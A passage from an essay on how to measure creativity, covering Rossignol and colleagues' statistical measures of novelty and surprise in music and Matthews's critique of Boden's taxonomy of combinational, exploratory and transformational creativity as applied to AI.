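A joyful segment with v = 0.6 and a = 0.8 scores 1, and so does an angry one with v = −0.6 and a = 0.8. But a piece can be full of emotion and still be bad. The estimates are also rough. In a study that Rossignol and colleagues cite, a program accounted for 58% of the variation in intensity but only 28% in positivity.

They measure novelty by turning each piece into an embedding and calculating its distance from the training pieces. They warn that music has no standard embedding, so two scores are comparable only if they use the same embedding. A piece may also have an unusual melody over a very common drum pattern. Averaging the scores for melody, harmony, rhythm and timbre favors pieces that are fairly new in every respect, while taking the highest score favors pieces with one striking departure. They recommend reporting both.

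One of their measures of surprise is the improbability, in bits, of each chord given the chords before it. The probabilities come from music that a given group of listeners probably knows. For 25-year-olds in 2025, this is everything released since 1950, plus classics such as Vivaldi's *The Four Seasons*. After the chords C, G, A minor, F and G, listeners expect C. Suppose that in the music they know, C follows 80% of the time and A minor 5%. Then C scores 0.3 bits and A minor 4.3. But A minor at this point is a standard device of tonal music, the deceptive cadence, so its high score reflects an unusual choice within the rules.

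Rossignol and colleagues recognise this problem and put rule changes in a separate category, "paradigm-shifting surprise". They conclude that nobody can measure it directly, because the rules of many genres are unclear and listeners may accept a new kind of music only much later. But they give three necessary conditions: the piece must be exceptionally novel, it must be exceptionally surprising, and existing models must be unable to interpret it.

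Even these conditions may be too strict. A late nineteenth-century composer could have written a piece that was ordinary for the time, full of modulations, but ended it in a different key from the one it began in. This would have dropped the rule of the home key while changing only a few bars, and the piece would have been only slightly more novel and surprising than its predecessors.

Listeners may also not distinguish novelty from surprise. Rossignol and colleagues cite an experiment by Salamanca and colleagues in which 43 people rated unfinished pieces for both, and the two sets of ratings were statistically indistinguishable. Rossignol and colleagues reply that a computer may be able to separate them, since a piece can be very different from everything in a collection and still be predictable from one bar to the next. They do not combine their measures into a single score. The weights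 for such a score would probably have to come from human judgements, which would bring back the subjectivity they wanted to avoid.

### Whether AI has outgrown the three kinds

With so many mismatches, one might prefer to drop the taxonomy. Matthews (2026), in *Disclosure and Dissolution*, argues that AI has outgrown it. Matthews is an artist and doctoral researcher at the University of the Arts London, and the paper is a short workshop essay that draws on art practice and reports no experiments. It makes roughly four arguments:

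- Boden had a human creator in mind, and last revised her framework in 2016, before AlphaZero and ChatGPT.
- Transformation is rare and takes effort, while AI produces work in enormous quantities. Either people will start calling too many things transformational, or most of what AI produces is not.
- Universities like the taxonomy because it makes AI look like sophisticated search, which is "not really creative" and therefore no threat to how they assess students. Matthews calls it a "comfort blanket".
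- Matthews works with AI as a collaborator, and Boden has no category for that.

*AI Virtue* (2026) raises a milder doubt about whether "creativity" would still be the right word for new kinds of transformation that AI might add.

I don't find the first two of Matthews's arguments convincing. Boden discussed computer programs at length in her 1990 book, and she defines her three kinds in terms of ideas and rules, which need not be human. She does not require effort either, since she counts Kekulé's idea of the benzene ring as creative, and he said he saw the ring while dozing by the fire. Making ten thousand proposals a day affects how often a model achieves transformation, but not whether any one proposal breaks a given rule.

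Matthews may be right about universities, but that is an objection to how people use the taxonomy, and not everyone uses it for comfort. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats Boden's three kinds as levels and suggests that reaching the third may be the hallmark of artificial superintelligence. The argument about collaboration is the strongest, because Boden's scheme can classify an idea that a user and a model reached together but does not help us decide whose idea it was.

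The best reason to keep the taxonomy is that it can distinguish between equally improbable ideas. Suppose a model trained on chemistry from before 1865 gives both the benzene ring and some very long chain a probability of one in a million. The two are equally novel statistically, but the ring breaks a rule, while the chain is another molecule of a familiar type. Boden compares a small change in a conceptual space to opening the door to an unvisited room, and a transformation to building a new house. She also requires that the broken rule be named, which lets other people check whether it really was a rule and whether dropping it leads to anything useful.

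This defence works less well for combination. No rule kept sleep and knitting apart, so combining them breaks no rule. Improbability is what matters here, so statistical measures come closest to Boden's meaning, provided that somebody also checks that the combination makes sense.
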